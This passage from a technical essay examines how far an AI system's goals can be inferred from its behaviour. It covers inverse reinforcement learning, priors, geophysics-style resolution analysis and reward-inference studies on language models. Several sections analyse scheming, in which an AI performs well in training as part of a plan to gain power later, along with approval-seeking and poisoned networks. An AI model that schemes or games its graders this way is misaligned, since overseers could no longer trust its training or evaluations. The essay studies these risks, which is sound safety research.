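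The two assistants now behave almost identically. On the new choice, the one that cares about helpfulness picks the more helpful reply 88 percent of the time, and the other does so 86 percent of the time. After watching the helpful assistant make 1,000 choices of each kind, an observer can estimate each log-odds to within about 0.1, but the weight on approval only to within about 1.4, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a weight of 0 from a weight of 2. Estimating that weight to within 0.1 would take about 190,000 choices of each kind. If the (1,0.9,0) choice were replaced with (1,−1,0), it would take about 480 of each kind.

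The sum of the two weights has an error of only σ, because when the estimated weight on approval is too high, the estimated weight on helpfulness is too low by almost the same amount. Menke warns that error bars on single parameters can mislead when the estimates are this strongly correlated. Here the record shows clearly that the assistant has at least one of the two motives, but an observer who saw only the two wide error bars might conclude that it contains hardly any information about either.

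The observer can reduce the noise by accepting a less specific answer. One method is to ignore the direction with the small singular value, and another, called damping, is to count it only in part:

| Treatment of the weak direction | What the approval estimate measures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in full | approval | 14σ |
| Count it by half | 0.74 · approval + 0.25 · helpfulness | 7σ |
| Ignore it | 0.47 · approval + 0.50 · helpfulness | 0.35σ |

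In the last row, the estimate is precise but hardly distinguishes the motives. It assigns an approval weight of 1.00 to the assistant that cares only about helpfulness and 0.95 to the one that cares only about approval.

Backus and Gilbert (1970) found the same trade-off in estimates of the Earth's interior, where averages over thinner layers have larger errors. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Backus-Gilbert Generalized Inverse and the Trade Off of Resolution and Variance*, this is because a narrow average depends on few data, while the errors in a wide one tend to cancel. An analyst can choose an acceptable error, such as half a percent, and then make the average as narrow as that limit allows.

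The same approach works when each measurement depends on several kinds of unknowns. For example, the frequencies at which the Earth vibrates depend on its density and on the speeds of two types of seismic wave. To isolate the density near a chosen depth, Masters and Gubbins (2003) looked for multipliers that make the weighted sum of the frequencies depend on density mainly near that depth, and as little as possible on the wave speeds. Similarly, the multipliers 10 and −10 in the formula for the approval weight remove the influence of helpfulness but increase the noise.

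### Resolution for whole reward functions

For a Boltzmann agent whose complete policy is known, the null space consists of all changes to the reward function by potential shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues point out that these changes form a linear subspace, since adding two of them or scaling one gives another. The canonicalization step in their STARC distance is a linear map that removes this subspace.

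Many such maps exist, and Skalse and Abate use the one that returns the equivalent reward function with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared rewards). This map is an orthogonal projection. It splits a reward function into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and keeps the perpendicular part.

Like the smallest-norm canonicalization, the resolution matrix for the smallest weights that fit a record is an orthogonal projection with the same null space as the data. The canonicalization therefore acts as a resolution matrix for reward functions, and applying it to the true reward function leaves only the part that can be inferred from a Boltzmann agent's complete policy. This is an interpretation of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, not a claim from their paper.

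We can work it out for the two-state world with γ = 0.9. The table gives the result of the projection for R1 and R2, and for two simpler goals that reward only one kind of move:

| True reward function | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 or R2 | −0.52 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| 1 for moving from A to B, otherwise 0 | −0.28 | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.25 |
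| 1 for moving from B to A, otherwise 0 | −0.22 | 0.25 | −0.28 | 0.25 |

The numbers for R1 and R2 resemble neither function, just as (1,1,1) matched neither assistant. They are a conventional label for the whole class of equivalent reward functions, and the fixed-policy method described earlier gives different numbers. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses an analogy with vector fields in physics to propose another representative for each class of reward functions that differ only by shaping.

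The estimated reward for staying in A is

0.75 · (stay in A) − 0.28 · (A to B) − 0.25 · (stay in B) − 0.22 · (B to A)

where each term in brackets is a true reward. The four multipliers add up to 0, so this is a contrast between rewards and not an average of them. It has to be, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. An estimate of −0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the agent dislikes staying in A, only that staying there compares badly with its other options.

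The diagonal entries of an orthogonal projection matrix sum to the number of independent quantities that the data determine. In the two-state world, the entries are 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 2, or one quantity per state. In the three-weight example with two kinds of choice, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which also sum to 2. In the earlier environment with 10 states and 4 actions, they sum to 30, the number of quantities that the policy fixes.

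The projection assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, so it leaves out sampling noise. The last two rows of the table are almost the same. An agent rewarded for entering B and one rewarded for leaving it both tend to go back and forth, since each has to make the other move before it can be rewarded again. Their policies differ only because the agents discount later rewards. With β = 1, the agent rewarded for entering B moves 63 percent of the time in A and 62 percent in B, and for the other agent the percentages are reversed. An observer would need thousands of choices in each state to tell them apart. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 would shrink the difference in log-odds from 0.05 to 0.005.

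Watching the agent in another environment adds rows, as a new kind of choice does for the three weights, and the new rows are most useful if they point in a different direction. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this difference for two experts who pursue the same reward in environments with different transition probabilities. It uses principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The smallest angle is always zero because no environment reveals a constant added to all rewards. The second-smallest angle limits the error when the observer uses the inferred reward in a new environment, and a larger angle gives a tighter limit. If the environments are nearly alike, all the angles are small, and the observer has the same difficulty as with (1,1,0) and (1,0.9,0). *Inferring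 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that observers who want a reward that transfers broadly should use environments that differ widely.

### Where the comparison with geophysics stops

Log-odds are linear in the weights for a one-step choice but not for a longer task, because the value of an action then depends on what the agent will do later, which also depends on the reward function. Geophysicists handle nonlinear problems by starting from a trial model and treating the forward map as linear close to it. Menke explains in a research note that the resulting resolution matrix is valid only near that model. For the Earth's vibrations, the UC San Diego notes report that the linear approximation works for changes of up to several percent, and models of the Earth's average structure are typically uncertain by only a few percent. An observer of an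 AI system rarely has a starting model this accurate.

Nonlinearity is less of a problem for Boltzmann agents than it could be, because their null space is the same for every reward function. What we can't learn from the complete policy therefore doesn't depend on a trial model. Only the singular values change, which changes the amount of noise in each direction.

There is no resolution matrix for an optimal agent, because its behavior gives inequalities rather than equations. Larian and colleagues instead measure ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights that fit, for people who teach a machine their goal through various kinds of error-free feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, since one demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two courses of action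 left the smallest region, because they can rank any pair, including courses of action that nobody following the goal would choose.

An observer can also measure resolution by simulation, without computing the whole resolution matrix. Masters describes a "spike test", in which the analyst sets one component of a model to 1 and the rest to 0, computes the data this model would produce, and runs the usual inference on them. The result is one column of the resolution matrix. For goals, the observer would simulate an agent that cares only about approval, record its choices in the same situations as the real system's, and check how much of the inferred goal is approval. A test with realistic amounts of data and noise would also reveal a weak direction like the one in (1,0.9,0). Testing every component of a large model takes too long, so Masters suggests concentrating on the most interesting features.

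Blurring is also more harmful for goals than for the Earth. An average density over 200 kilometers of depth is a useful fact about that region because neighboring depths have something in common. Backus and Gilbert's measure of sharpness relies on this, penalizing an average more for including distant depths than nearby ones. Helpfulness and approval have no such natural distance between them. Their average isn't a coarser description of the assistant's goal, and the two motives may lead to opposite actions in the situations that worry an observer.

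The analyst also chooses the list of components, and can't tell from the resolution matrix whether any are missing. According to Masters, global models of the Earth's interior built from smooth wave patterns called spherical harmonics typically can't capture anything smaller than about 2,000 kilometers across. They miss the slabs of sinking rock that geophysicists most want to see, even though many of the measurements are sensitive to smaller structures. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that searching only for feature weights simplifies the inference but requires knowing what the features are.

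Suppose the observer in the three-weight example overlooks approval and lists only helpfulness and brevity. The two kinds of choice then become (1,0) and (0,1), the resolution matrix is the identity, and the errors are small. The observer infers a weight of 2 on helpfulness for the assistant that cares only about approval, and this model fits every choice in the record.

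## How much of an inferred goal comes from the prior?

The prior determines every part of an inferred goal that the behavior leaves undetermined, and observing more behavior of the same kind doesn't reduce its share. For the assistant whose helpfulness and approval always vary together, the record determines two independent combinations of the three weights, and the prior determines the rest. Any method that returns a single goal from an ambiguous record therefore relies on a prior, even if the analyst never states one.

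### Getting a single answer

The usual way to get one answer from an ill-posed problem is regularization, which means adding a preference for some solutions over others. The best-known form takes its name from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Given measurements d and a forward map d = Gm, the analyst chooses the unknowns m that minimize

|Gm − d|² + λ|m|²

The first term measures how badly m fits the data and the second how large the unknowns are. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, many solutions can tie for the best fit. For any positive λ there is exactly one minimum:

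m_est = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ Gᵀd

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula also makes the answer stable, because along a direction with singular value s it multiplies errors by s/(s² + λ) instead of 1/s, and this factor never exceeds 1/(2√λ). The damping in the previous section is an example of this method.

In the three-weight example, where the recorded log-odds were 2 for (1,1,0) and 1 for (0,0,1), Tikhonov's method with λ = 0.01 gives weights of 0.995 on helpfulness, 0.995 on approval and 0.990 on brevity. The even split between helpfulness and approval comes entirely from the preference for small weights. Weights of (2,0,1) and (1,1,1) both fit the data perfectly, but the method favors (1,1,1) because its squares add up to 3 rather than 5.

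The split also depends on the units. Suppose the analyst doubles the scale for scoring approval, so the same choice becomes (1,2,0). The smallest weights that fit are now 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.8 on approval. Approval then accounts for 1.6 of the log-odds of 2, and helpfulness for 0.4. The assistant now appears to care mostly about approval, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

Tikhonov's method gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with a particular prior. Suppose the analyst believes in advance that each weight comes independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each measurement has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of m given the data is proportional to

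exp(−|Gm − d|² / 2σ²) · exp(−|m|² / 2τ²)

The first factor is the likelihood, the probability of the data if m is true, and the second is the prior. The most probable m minimizes |Gm − d|² + (σ²/τ²)|m|², which is Tikhonov's formula with λ = σ²/τ². For example, measurement errors of about σ = 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of τ = 1 give a λ of about 0.01.

The Bayesian version also shows how uncertain the answer is, because it describes all possible solutions and their relative probabilities. *Inverse problems* (Stuart, 2010) reviews the theory for cases where the unknown is a whole function, such as the density at every point in a planet. Stuart adds that the Bayesian approach forces analysts to address modeling questions clearly and precisely.

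### What more data can't change

Suppose the three weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If h is the weight on helpfulness and a the weight on approval, their sum and their difference each have mean 0 and variance 2. They are uncorrelated:

Cov(h + a, h − a) = Var(h) − Var(a) = 1 − 1 = 0

The sum and difference are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so they are independent, and measuring the sum provides no evidence about the difference. After n measurements, the variance of the sum is 1/(1/2 + n/σ²), which approaches zero as n grows. The difference keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 2 no matter how many choices are observed.

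This is easy to miss from the error bars on the individual weights. The variance of each weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and then stops falling, so an observer might think the record had begun to separate the two motives. But however long they watch the same assistant, an observer who expected weights of 2 and 0 at the start will still estimate a difference of 2, and one who expected 0 and 2 will estimate −2.

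For linear problems with Gaussian priors, a formula gives the prior's share exactly:

m_est = R · m_true + (I − R) · m_prior + noise

R is the resolution matrix and m_prior is the prior mean. In each direction, the prior supplies the fraction of the estimate that the data don't resolve. For a direction in the null space, that fraction is 100 percent, however much data there is.

In other cases, the prior's share can fall slowly. In the earlier case where the closest available test was (1,0.9,0), the record in principle determined both weights. But after 1,000 choices of each kind, the prior used here still supplies about 79 percent of the estimate in the direction that separates helpfulness from approval. At that point, the expected estimate for an assistant with true weights of 2 and 0 is about 1.24 and 0.79. After 190,000 choices of each kind, the prior's share is down to 2 percent.

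A prior can also link the undetermined difference to something the record does determine. Suppose the observer believes that an assistant's weight on brevity has a correlation of 0.6 with its weight on helpfulness and −0.6 with its weight on approval. If the record shows a weight of 1 on brevity, the expected difference between helpfulness and approval rises from 0 to 1.2, and its variance falls from 2 to 0.56. The observer is now about 95 percent sure that the assistant cares more about helpfulness, although no choice in the record separated the two motives.

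An observer who reverses the signs of the two correlations will be 95 percent sure of the opposite after seeing the same record. The record is equally probable under both priors, so it can't show which signs are right. Other evidence might, such as a study of many assistants whose goals are already known.

If the prior strongly correlates the weights on helpfulness and approval, the observer is confident from the start that the two weights are similar. With a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1 for each weight, the variance of their difference is 0.2 before the observer has seen any behavior, and the record of behavior doesn't change it.

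### How inverse reinforcement learning chooses

Ng and Russell's maximum margin rule picks the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the most. In the two-state world with rewards x for state A and y for state B, the agent's behavior showed only that y is at least x. Larger rewards give larger margins, so the analyst also has to limit the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives x = −1 and y = 1, which adds the assumption that the agent prefers B as strongly as the limit allows.

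Maximum-entropy methods choose a probability distribution over courses of action, not over reward functions. Many such distributions match the averages in a record, such as how often the agent visits B, and these methods pick the most random one. Doing so adds the assumption that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward, but it doesn't determine which of the reward functions that fit the record is the true one.

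When several goals fit the observed choices equally well, the search procedure may in practice determine which one is inferred. Suppose a program adjusts the three weights step by step to make the observed choices more probable. Each step changes the weights on helpfulness and approval equally, because the two always vary together in the record. A search that starts from (0,0,0) ends at (1,1,1), and one that starts from (1,−1,0) ends at (2,0,1), so the starting point acts as a prior.

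Bayesian IRL makes the prior explicit. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual formula for the probability of a reward function R given demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π π_R(a | s)

The product runs over all observed pairs of state and action, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy for R. Each observed choice multiplies a reward function's probability by how well that function predicted the choice. If an observer thinks an assistant is three times as likely to aim at truth as at the graders' approval, a million correct replies that both goals predict equally well leave the odds at 3 to 1.

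*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that most other IRL methods amount to finding the most probable reward function under some prior and some measure of fit. A uniform prior suits an analyst who knows only the range of the rewards, while a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits one who expects the rewards to be close to particular values. But choosing a range is also an assumption. In the earlier example of a changed discount factor, the range determined how likely the prediction was to reverse.

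Assigning a probability to every reward function is more useful than making a single estimate, because an observer can then plan for the bad cases. But according to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), computing these probabilities exactly is intractable even in the simplest settings, so programs approximate them by sampling. Reporting only the average reward function can also mislead. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Choi and Kim's result that this average may not produce the observed behavior, because it includes infinitely many reward functions that don't.

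### Checking the prior's influence

An observer can test how much a conclusion depends on the prior by repeating the inference under several priors and seeing which results stay the same. The table shows the results for the three-weight example, assuming enough observed choices to make noise negligible. Each prior is Gaussian and differs from the one in the first row only as described.

| Prior | h + a | Brevity | h − a | Chance that h is larger |
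|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean 0, variance 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 ± 1.4 | 50% |
| Expected helpfulness is 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 ± 1.4 | 92% |
| Variance of approval is 4 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 ± 1.8 | 25% |
| Brevity goes with helpfulness | 2 | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | 95% |
| Brevity goes with approval | 2 | 1 | −1.2 ± 0.7 | 5% |

All five priors give the same sum and the same weight on brevity, so the observer can report both. Which motive comes out stronger depends entirely on the prior, so the observer should report that the record doesn't determine it. The third row is equivalent to the change of units described above.

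The check also shows when a new test has worked. Suppose the observer adds the choice about the flawed plan, where helpfulness and approval conflict, and measures log-odds of 2 with an error of 0.1. The five priors then give differences between 1.94 and 2.00.

Agreement among priors is reassuring only if they differ in the ways that matter. If the observer leaves approval off the list of features, every prior leads to a weight of 2 on helpfulness. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in comparing language models. If an automated judge favors long responses and there are no unbiased human ratings, judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The paper recommends sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a conclusion moves when an assumption fails to some degree, and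 partial identification, which gives a range instead of a single value.

### Why counting goals requires a measure

An analyst who counts the goals that fit the behavior, and concludes that the system probably has one of the most common kind, still has to choose a prior. Infinitely many goals fit, so counting them requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each region of the set receives.

In the three-weight example, some goals have positive weights on helpfulness and approval that add up to 2. If every helpfulness weight from 0 to 2 is equally likely, there is a 50 percent chance that helpfulness is the stronger motive. That chance falls to 10 percent if the analyst instead treats every ratio of approval to helpfulness from 0 to 10 as equally likely, and rises to 90 percent if the analyst does the same with the ratio of helpfulness to approval.

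*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox in geometry. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different description of the chord as uniformly distributed, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. According to the essay, the same applies to a "random" goal.

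### The counting argument for scheming

The best-known attempt to count goals concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, presents the argument as follows:

1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
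2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has a reason to score well now, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well in training.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which assumes that training picks uniformly among individual models. Whole classes of models may differ in ways that affect training. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because many routes lead to it and we don't know what training favors. Carlsmith's overall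 estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25 percent for goal-directed AIs that are trained with standard methods and understand their own training.

Even a huge ratio of scheming goals to other goals can be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training can cut the set of remaining goals in half. A preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 of these steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million. But if both kinds of AI behave identically in training, they earn the same reward, so reward doesn't favor either kind. A preference could arise if schemers perform slightly worse because they spend effort on planning, or if the training method favors some internal structures over others.

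Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, a network might be trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on the remaining problems. Counting these functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but real networks often succeed.

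Networks can also learn the bad functions. Other researchers deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such networks even though they lie close to the good ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume all possible outcomes of training are equally likely, and they put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

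A common reply is that they counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings of them can compute the same function. If a network has N adjustable bits and a function needs only k of them, the other bits are free, so 2^(N−k) settings compute that function. A function that needs 100 fewer bits than another has 2^100 times as many settings. Counting settings therefore favors simple functions, which often generalize well. One commenter on the essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

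This reply makes counting workable in principle, but the result then depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose there are a million scheming goals, and each needs 10 more bits than the intended goal. Together they have almost 1,000 times as many settings as the intended goal. If each needs 30 more bits, they have about a thousandth as many.

The commenters also disagree about what past successes show. A small change to CoinRun's training levels was enough to make agents go for the coin, even though a vast number of stranger policies also fit those levels. This suggests training favors natural goals over strange ones. But CoinRun agents were too simple to scheme. A much more capable AI could pursue a strange goal by giving the right answers during training, so this evidence may not apply to it.

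Replies to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* also argue that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure, unless the measure has very specific information built into it. The essay's author responds that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A small share of the possibilities isn't evidence of a low probability when the selection process favors that share, and we don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favors friendly goals.

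### What training supplies

The training process could supply a prior that doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of description. Training starts from random parameters, so each function has some probability of being the one the network computes before it sees any data. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize well mainly because good solutions take up more of the parameter space than bad ones, so training is more likely to find them.

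Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated these volumes. Starting from a trained network's parameters, they measured how far the parameters can move in many random directions before the network's outputs change by more than a small amount, and used these distances to estimate the volume around the network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability of drawing such a network at random at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

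They also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they used only training images on which the two networks behaved alike, so volume can carry information that a behavioral record lacks. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they don't know how close the estimates are to the true volumes, and for much of training the poisoned network had the larger one. A prior over goals would also need the total volume of all networks with a given goal, not just the volume around one of them.

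Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested how much of a network's success comes from volume and how much from the training method. They studied small image classifiers whose parameters could each take only two values. They used a random walk through the possible settings to estimate how many fit all the training images and how accurately those settings classified new ones. In one case, a typical setting that fit 600 handwritten digits classified 75 percent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, reached 88.5 percent.

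Gradient descent beat typical random solutions by 21 to 30 percentage points with only 30 training images, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce. If this holds for goals, simple volume estimates would be less reliable, because training data may contain very few situations that separate one goal from another.

The volume hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the effects of training order. Brown and Young's maze agents still favored features of their first object after training on a second. If only volume and the final fit mattered, an agent's first task should have no effect once the agent has fully trained on a different one.

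Theory offers some support for a bias toward simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the parameter space implements functions that much narrower networks could also compute. It remains open whether the bias favors all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

Even a strong bias toward simplicity might not favor one kind of goal over another. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's goal may be simpler, since it can be almost anything. But schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a simpler goal saves only the few parameters needed to make one concept the goal instead of another. A schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to act on its real aim, and Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs the benefit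 of a simpler goal. Belrose and Pope add that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

A prior from training assigns probabilities to networks, but a single network can fit several goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and goal describe exactly the same network as the true pair, so the prior doesn't distinguish between them. Even an observer who knew how often training produces each possible network would need an assumption about planning to turn those frequencies into a prior over goals.

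## What have attempts to infer language models' objectives found?

Researchers have inferred reward functions that predict fairly well which outputs a trained language model favors. They can also use some of these functions to train the original model to behave in much the same way. In most experiments, the researchers had chosen the training reward themselves, so they could check the inferred reward against it. The results don't show that the inferred reward is the only one that fits the model's behavior, and the few studies of models with unknown objectives depend on extra information or strong assumptions.

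### From prompts and completions to a reward

Most of these experiments study models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely while penalizing large changes from the original model. The observer collects outputs from before and after this training and looks for a reward function that explains the difference.

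To apply IRL, researchers usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion as a single action, after which the task ends. There are no later steps, so the value of a completion is simply its reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, derive the reward from the standard RLHF objective. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then for prompt p and completion o

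R(p,o) = w · ln[ P_tuned(o | p) / P_untuned(o | p) ] + f(p)

Here w is the strength of the penalty, and f(p) is a number that depends only on the prompt. Suppose training raises one reply's probability from 10 to 40 percent and lowers another's from 30 to 20 percent. The first reply's reward must then exceed the second's by w · ln 6, or about 1.8w.

Beigi and colleagues prove that when w is fixed and the observer has unlimited samples, the only remaining ambiguity is f(p), which is one free number per prompt. It is the one-step version of the potentials Φ(s). The observer can tell which of two answers to the same question earns more reward, but not whether the model earns more reward on one question than on another.

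Like the Boltzmann model with rewards of the form R(s,a), the formula also fits any behavior in which every option has some probability, so finding a reward function is no evidence that the tuned model has a goal. The inferred reward also reflects only what training changed. If the original model already flattered its users and training didn't change that habit, the habit has no effect on the inferred reward.

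In practice, observers have samples rather than exact probabilities, so they train a scoring function to tell which of two completions came from the tuned model and which from the original. With enough data and flexibility, the function that does this best is the reward in the formula, up to f(p). Researchers treat the tuned model's completion as "preferred" and the original model's as "rejected," although the tuned model never chooses between them.

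### Recovering a toxicity reward

A group at Imperial College London, with outside collaborators, ran three of the main studies, all on models trained to avoid toxic language. The first, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), used two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers kept each model's internal representation of a text fixed and trained a single linear layer on top to give non-toxic text a higher reward than toxic text. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger.

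These figures come from favorable conditions. The training data were 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences from a public dataset, which stood in for the outputs of a badly behaved model and a perfectly trained one, so the task was close to ordinary toxicity classification. In a second condition, RLHF had barely changed how toxic the outputs were, and the smaller model's inferred reward did no better than chance. Even in the favorable condition, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99 percent of non-toxic test sentences but only half of the toxic ones, according to an error analysis in the appendix. That is about 75 percent accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each.

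Joselowitz and colleagues also looked for ambiguity in the inferred reward. They saved it at each of 60 stages of training and found eight versions that classified sentences about equally well but assigned them different rewards. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses.

Part of this variety is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. The versions may also rank toxic sentences differently, which would matter more. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because practitioners can pick the version that suits their purpose. That may be reasonable for someone training a new model, but someone who wants to know what an existing model is aiming at would be supplying a prior by picking a version.

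The researchers then retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. For the 70-million-parameter model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 percent to 22.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent under the true reward. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because neither reward reduced toxicity much.

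### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. The true reward was again known, because a toxicity classifier scored the outputs during RLHF in one task and a helpfulness reward model scored them in the other.

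The method has four ingredients:

- The reward is linear, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of features taken from the language model's own representation of the text and θ is the list of weights to infer.
- The prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and the same variance.
- The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. The probability that the tuned model's output o⁺ beats the untuned model's output o⁻ is 1/(1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])), where α is a fixed constant.
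- The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with a Gaussian that treats the weights as uncorrelated.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs of outputs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the final reward scored the tuned model's output higher in 75 percent of pairs. It scored a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83 percent of the time. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 77 and 92 percent. On the helpfulness task, both models' rewards scored the tuned output higher in about 73 percent of pairs.

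The inferred reward clearly tracks toxicity, but it may track other things too. On a set of high-risk prompts, between 12 and 26 percent of the untuned models' completions were toxic. If the untuned outputs in the pairs were toxic at similar rates, a rule that only detected toxic text could identify the tuned output in at most 26 percent of pairs and would have to guess in the rest, so its accuracy would be at most about 63 percent. To reach 75 percent, the reward must use finer differences in toxicity or other traits that changed during training, such as style. The pairs don't show which of these traits the true reward favored and which were side effects of training.

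### Whether a narrower posterior means an identified goal

Bou and colleagues argue that their procedure systematically reduces non-identifiability. Their main evidence is the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower number means that the posterior fills a smaller volume. An ablation in the appendix compares inference in a single round with the five-round procedure for Llama-3.2-1B:

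| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the tuned output | 76% | 75% |
| Scores non-toxic above toxic text | 80% | 83% |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

The difference of 701 means the volume is about 10^152 times smaller. But the volume is a product over all the weights, and Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers. If the method has one weight per number, the typical weight's standard deviation is only about 16 percent smaller after five rounds than after one.

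It isn't clear why there is a difference at all. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after five rounds is proportional to

prior · L1 · L2 · L3 · L4 · L5

where each L is the likelihood of one round's data. This is the same product that an analyst gets by using all the data at once. If both runs used the same pairs, an exact calculation would give identical posteriors, so the gap would have to come from the approximation or from the computing effort. The five-round procedure had 3,000 optimization steps per round, or 15,000 in all.

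Bou and colleagues don't state in the appendix whether both runs used the same pairs. Elsewhere, they use "single-round" for the estimate after the first of the five rounds, which suggests the single run may have had only a fifth of the data. In that case, the extra data could explain the narrowing. Five times as much data can divide each variance by up to five, which could lower the log-determinant of 2,048 weights by up to about 3,300.

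A falling log-determinant wouldn't show that the objective had been identified, even if the comparison were fair. For the assistant whose helpfulness and approval always vary together, the log-determinant of the exact posterior falls without limit as data accumulate, yet nobody can tell from them which motive the assistant has.

Treating the weights as uncorrelated makes this worse. The best approximation of this kind sets each weight's variance to what it would be if all the other weights were known. Suppose the two weights have priors with variance 1, and the observer measures their sum as 2 with an error of 0.1:

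| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Exact posterior | Uncorrelated approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Weight on approval | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Difference between them | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The data can't determine the weight on approval, but the approximation still gives a narrow estimate of about 1.0 ± 0.1, even if the assistant's true weights are 2 and 0.

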